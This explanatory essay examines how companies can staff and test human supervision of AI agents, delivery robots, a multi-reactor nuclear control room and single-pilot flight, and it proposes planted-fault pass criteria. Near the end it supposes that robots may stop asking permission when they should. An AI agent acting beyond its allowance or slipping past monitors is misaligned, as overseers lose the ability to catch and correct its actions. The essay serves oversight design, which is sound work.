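Companies have mostly let each person supervise the agents they start. In autumn 2026, Anthropic studied its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the agents employees worked with directly ran for six hours for every hour employees worked, and they call human attention the bottleneck.

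According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a typical member of the engineering and research staff would need 424 hours, at 250 words a minute, to read what their agents write in a week. That is full-time work for more than ten people, so supervisors cannot read everything. They also don't need to, just as nobody reads every command a delivery robot sends to its wheels. The figure therefore does little to show how much supervision is needed.

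Staff are spending more of their effort on what Anthropic calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to manage them. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the share of meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent, but does not specify clearly whether this is a share of sessions or of working time. Hochstein reads the study's figures as time and notes that the share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29 per cent. Either way, a staffing plan that counts only the approval of agents' work leaves out a large and growing task.

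Accounts of how long the agents wait also differ. According to the Korean summary, waiting for a person took up about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80 per cent of the delays to waiting for a person, which could be much less time. A waiting software agent doesn't block an ambulance, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The company could let most of them wait and save its supervisors' attention for urgent cases.

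Supervisors need to know which cases are urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as insistently as for a bleeding finger. Some staff have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and some have one agent review another's output. Sorting by urgency should help for the same reason a filter helps a tired reviewer, but if the sorting agent mistakes a serious case for a routine one, the supervisor sees it late or not at all.

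Programmers elsewhere use AI in similar ways when they review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 per cent of respondents had used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Fewer had used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention (25 per cent) or which pull request to look at first (13 per cent). Fourteen per cent had used agents to assign reviews to other agents.

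Volunteer projects seem to focus human review on the wrong contributions. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most contributions made by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, contributions from people with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than contributions from core members. The pattern was reversed for contributions written without AI. A company would normally want the closest checks on work by people who know the code least, especially since novices have less success with agents.

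Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, order it to repeat the work or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. These people need time for this in their normal workload. The recommendation applies the earlier division of powers to software and adds the power to withdraw access. A robot's supervisor rarely needs to change what the robot can access, but withdrawing an agent's passwords may be the quickest way to limit harm.

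Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. The interviewees described value to their business, so the finding doesn't show which team structure catches the most failures.

### Can human supervision scale?

Telukunta and colleagues argue that it can't without help from machines. They start from a principle that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s, the law of requisite variety. It holds that a controller can keep a system within limits only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances that occur. In their version, supervision works only if

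H × G ≥ V

where H is the variety that people can handle, V is the variety of the agents' behaviour at its peak, and G is how far tools multiply what people can do. If V grows with every new agent while H stays fixed, people without tools must eventually fall behind.

The argument is convincing about people who try to check everything unaided, and both the 424 hours of reading and the ninefold rise in unreviewed code fit it. But supervision may still work as the number of agents grows. A hundred agents that make the same mistake need one correction, so V may grow much more slowly than the fleet. The formula is also hard to use, because a company would need to count kinds of behaviour that it hasn't seen yet. Telukunta and colleagues classified public incidents, tools and deployments to support their framework, but they didn't compare teams with different kinds of help.

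The most direct evidence for machine help comes from Anthropic's permission experiment, in which a filter blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The results from He and colleagues are consistent with this, since reversals did not rise as AI review replaced much of the human review. But neither study measured how much serious harm gets through when people see only the cases that software selects. This gap matters more when the software and the agent are copies of one model, because both may miss the same errors.

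Tiered review is a way to use software for most checks without relying on it for all of them. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads. For the grocery company, the tiers might look like this:

| Change | Check before use |
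|---|---|
| Wording in the customer app | Automated tests and an AI reviewer |
| A new way of choosing routes | The same, plus one programmer who reads the changed lines |
| When a robot must stop or ask for help | The same, plus a second programmer working separately and a trial in a simulator |

Someone should also read a random sample of the lowest-tier changes, or nobody will learn what the AI reviewer misses. If ten of 1,000 such changes in a month contain a serious fault, a sample of 100 has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one, though the person reading it may not recognise the fault.

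Telukunta and colleagues would also adjust an agent's autonomy automatically, giving it more freedom while its decisions are good and less when too many are bad. Reducing autonomy automatically makes sense because the restriction can take effect before a supervisor has found the cause. Increasing it automatically is riskier because a long run of apparently good decisions may mean that the agent is reliable or that its reviewers have stopped finding its mistakes. A person should therefore check how thorough the reviews were before moving any kind of change to a lower tier.

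## How can a staffing plan be tested?

The grocery company can start checking how thorough its supervisors are before any robots are on the streets. To test its plan for a team of four, it would list their tasks, estimate their workload, simulate the shift on a computer, and then put real crews through ordinary and failure scenarios. It would also have to keep measuring after launch, because the work will change.

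### Tasks and load

Requests from robots are the easiest tasks to count, and they fill 75 per cent of the four supervisors' time. A complete task list also includes calls from the fire brigade, log entries and questions from colleagues. If these other tasks take each supervisor six minutes an hour, utilisation rises to 85 per cent. If they also arrive at random and last about as long as the robots' requests, the average wait in a shared queue rises from 23 seconds to about 52 seconds.

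The list should also state how long each task can wait and who can do it. For example, a log entry can wait until the evening, but a robot on a tram line needs attention immediately.

### Simulating the team

Queue formulas work for simple cases, such as identical supervisors and a steady stream of requests. For more complicated teams, researchers use discrete-event simulation, in which a program keeps a clock and a list of upcoming events and jumps from one event to the next. Suppose robot 17 asks for help at 9:00:10. If a supervisor is free, the program randomly picks how long the answer will take from a realistic range, say 38 seconds, and schedules it to end at 9:00:48. If everyone is busy, the request joins the queue. After thousands of simulated shifts, the company can see how often a robot waits longer than is safe, and what happens if a fire closes two streets during a lunch break.

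Cummings and Mekdeci built a model of this kind at MIT for several people supervising a mixed fleet. They based it on their rescue-mission experiment with functional and divisional teams. The inputs are events, which come either from outside, such as a new contact on the map, or from the vehicles and people themselves. The servers are the operators, who each take time to handle an event. A task allocation mechanism assigns each event to an operator based on the team's structure and the current situation. In a functional team, for example, only the operator of the aid vehicles can drop aid.

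The model's results fell within the experiment's 95 per cent confidence intervals for all four combinations of team structure and timing. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because Cummings and Mekdeci had used the same experiment to build the model, and an experiment with ten teams tends to give wide intervals. They said they needed more data to be confident in the model's predictions.

The model also leaves out some causes of failed supervision. McDonald (2010), in *A Discrete Event Simulation Model For Unstructured Supervisory Control Of Unmanned Vehicles*, points out that it assumes people can clearly see when an event happens. He built a version for unannounced events, such as a victim appearing on a robot's camera, and compared it with results from the searches with 24 robots. He also varied the assumed average times to see how much a wrong estimate would distort the model's results.

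Other researchers have made these models more realistic by adding human behaviour. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings added a measured link between how busy people are and how slowly they notice a vehicle that needs them. With this link, the model reproduced existing data and predicted results for other combinations of vehicles more accurately. Gao and colleagues improved their model significantly by including "backup", in which team members take over each other's work or correct each other's mistakes.

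Both improvements depended on data from real people, so a company can't find such effects through simulation alone. DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, notes that combat simulations model autonomous machines in detail but represent their operators poorly. Simulation is therefore more useful for rejecting a plan than for approving one. If four simulated supervisors who never get tired or distracted can't keep up with the queue, four real ones probably won't either. If the simulated team does keep up, the company still has to find out whether real people would notice a barrier at the edge of the camera image.

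### Three operators for 12 reactors

NuScale Power, an American company, designed a nuclear plant with up to 12 small reactors and one control room. US rules didn't cover more than two reactors per control room, and they required an operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, so a full plant would have needed 12 people at the controls. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a footnote in the rules suggested a crew of six for just three reactors. NuScale first proposed six operators for all 12 reactors, then cut the number to three.

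NuScale Power's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), published with the evaluation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the company tested the smaller crew. NuScale first identified 27 tasks for the technical adviser, who had been part of the six-person crew. The NRC had introduced this role after the Three Mile Island accident to provide engineering expertise. The control room supervisor already shared 17 of the tasks, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were administrative tasks that could wait. The company reassigned all 27 to the remaining crew.

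In May 2019, two three-person crews each went through three scenarios in a simulator of the control room. The operators had had 380 hours of training for an earlier test and 34 more for this one. In one scenario, a reactor core suffered damage that the crew could not prevent. Another combined a serious event at one reactor with problems at a second, and the third affected every reactor at once. NuScale wrote new scenarios because it had published the ones from its 2016 test of six-person crews. Only three of the 20 events in the new scenarios had come up in training.

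The crews completed every time-limited task on time. In one trial, they left an administrative task unfinished to deal with something more urgent. Average workload for the three roles ranged from 13 to 21 on a scale of 100, with a single peak of 80 from a supervisor in the scenario with unavoidable core damage. Situation awareness scores averaged 97 per cent.

NuScale also had three-person crews practise on the 2016 scenarios, which allowed a more direct comparison with the six-person crews. The two groups had similar workloads and the same average awareness score, 93 per cent. The participants could have found these scenarios in the company's files, though the NRC thought it unlikely that they had.

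In May 2021, the NRC accepted a minimum crew of two senior operators and one reactor operator, with no technical adviser. A plant owner must still apply for an exemption and show that its plant meets several conditions. The plant must stay safe without any operator action in the accidents it is designed to withstand. For rarer accidents, there may be only two important human actions, both simple enough for one person to complete from the control room. The owner must also keep the displays that help operators notice problems, and give the crew specified training.

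The six trials suggest that three people can do the work, but they are weak evidence by themselves. A crew that failed one scenario in three would still pass six in a row about 9 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews fail fewer than one scenario in 20, NuScale would have needed 59 trials without a failure. The design of the reactors supports the approval much more strongly, because it limits the harm if three people can't do the work. The advisory committee noted that the reactors need no operator intervention for 72 hours in any of the accidents they are designed to withstand, and that shutting one down is simple.

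The test also left out some conditions. All three operators were in the control room from the start, although the plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on site. The NRC accepted this because the other two could manage the few simple actions required. NuScale designed the scenarios to create a high workload, so they did not test whether a crew would notice a small fault at the end of a quiet night.

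The advisory committee supported the plan but warned that operators might come to trust the computer interface too much. It recommended drills in which the interface fails partially and confusingly, as well as completely. It also wanted extra engineering expertise in the control room during the first start-up, until the plant had experience of running several reactors together.

### One pilot awake

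Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned a study to determine whether solo periods of about two and a half hours could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) works through a list of situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and considers what would change if one pilot were asleep. It also draws on earlier research, interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. EASA reports that in one of these experiments, pilots used an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024, and researchers assessed their workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and after failures.

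Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. One reason was that it was hard to detect when the pilot flying had become ill or fallen asleep. In a 1971 simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. No available instrument could detect it as well as a human colleague. A cabin crew member who looked in every 15 minutes would discover a problem seven and a half minutes late on average, even if they recognised it immediately.

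A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. In one experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned. The returning pilot may not be fully alert, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes.

The experiments did not show that grogginess made crews perform worse. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But that pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the fire itself wakes the pilot. It also had few participants.

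This study tested the quiet hours that NuScale's scenarios left out. Pilots flying alone reported boredom throughout, and 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well the systems supporting a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details of those systems. Their conclusion is therefore not proof that the idea is unsafe. AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend operating large airliners with a single pilot.

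In both cases, whoever wanted the smaller crew had the burden of proof. NuScale could meet it largely because its reactors can wait for help. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and if it suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, each pilot has only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. A delivery robot at the kerb can usually wait for help, but one on a tram line may need it within seconds. The grocery company should therefore test its smallest proposed crew on tram-line incidents first.

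### Pass criteria

The number of crossings a supervisor approves and the hours she spends at her screen show only that she is active. Someone who approves 200 crossings without looking at the street would score well on both. Planted faults are a better test because the company knows the right response. It could combine several measures:

| Measure | What to record | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
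| Detection rate | Share of planted faults that somebody stops or reports | At least 90% |
| False interventions | Share of safe crossings that somebody blocks | At most 5% |
| Time to intervene | Time from the first visible sign of a fault until the robot is safe | Always less than the time until harm |
| Awareness of limits | Share of situations in which supervisors correctly predict what the robot will do | At least 80% |

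These pass marks are invented, and a real company should base its own on the harm that a miss would cause. It needs to count false interventions because a supervisor could catch every fault by stopping every robot. It should measure the time to intervene from when the fault becomes visible, since starting when the supervisor opens the case would leave out the time she took to notice the fault. An average time would also mislead, because 19 quick interventions can hide one that came too late.

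Supervisors can know what is happening on the street without being aware of the robot's limits. To test this awareness, the company could show them 20 street scenes and ask whether the robot would cross safely, ask for help or make a mistake without asking. A supervisor who expects the robot to ask for help at every barrier won't look for the barriers it fails to recognise.

The company should set the pass marks before the trials. Otherwise, if crews catch only 70 per cent of faults a week before the launch, managers may decide that 70 per cent is enough. The trials also need many faults, because a crew that catches 27 out of 30 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 74 to 98 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is above 90 per cent, a crew would have to catch 29 out of 29. The company should spread the faults across several crews, because the results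 from a single crew of four would mainly reflect the abilities of those four people.

Even a large trial will probably overstate how well a team performs at work, because volunteers in a two-hour test know that something is about to happen. The company could reduce this difference by hiding a few faults in full shifts, including night shifts. It can't plant a failure that nobody has thought of, but it could ask someone outside the design team to write some of the scenarios.

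### When the agent changes after the test

A test result may also stop applying when the agent changes. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing military and other systems and identified eight assumptions that AI agents weaken. One assumption is that test evidence stays current, which may not hold if an agent's memory changes its behaviour between updates.

Under one proposal, armed forces would have to keep renewing their decision to use an agent in command and control. They would introduce the agent in stages, monitor its behaviour and repeat the original tests. Commanders would also define the conditions under which old evidence expires and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The evidence would support narrow claims, such as how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs, but not a general claim that the system is safe.

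These proposals apply mainly to the agent, not to the people supervising it. Richard and colleagues leave how to test supervision to later research, which would need experiments with people. Armed forces are going ahead without those methods. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

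An approval can set conditions that allow for later changes, as NuScale's did. The simulator modelled reactors that each produced 50 megawatts of electricity, but the company was already planning a 60-megawatt version. The NRC reasoned that the staffing plan could still apply if the new reactors met the same conditions. Otherwise, NuScale would have to evaluate the crew's workload again. When the NRC reviewed a later design, the US460, its control room was not yet complete, so the NRC required further checks that operators could keep the plant safe.

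The grocery company could similarly approve four supervisors for up to 40 robots and four requests a minute, using the current software. If an update changed when robots ask for help, the company would first install it on five robots and repeat some of the planted faults.

Between updates, the company should watch for gradual changes in supervisors' performance. If it plants 20 faults a month, a team that still catches 90 per cent of faults on average will catch 16 or fewer in about 13 per cent of months by chance. One bad month is therefore a reason to look more closely, but not proof of a decline. Results for a whole quarter would be more reliable.

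A fall in the number of requests also needs checking, because the robots may have become better at crossing roads or may be failing to ask permission when they should. To find out which, someone would have to watch recordings of a random sample of crossings that robots made without asking permission.
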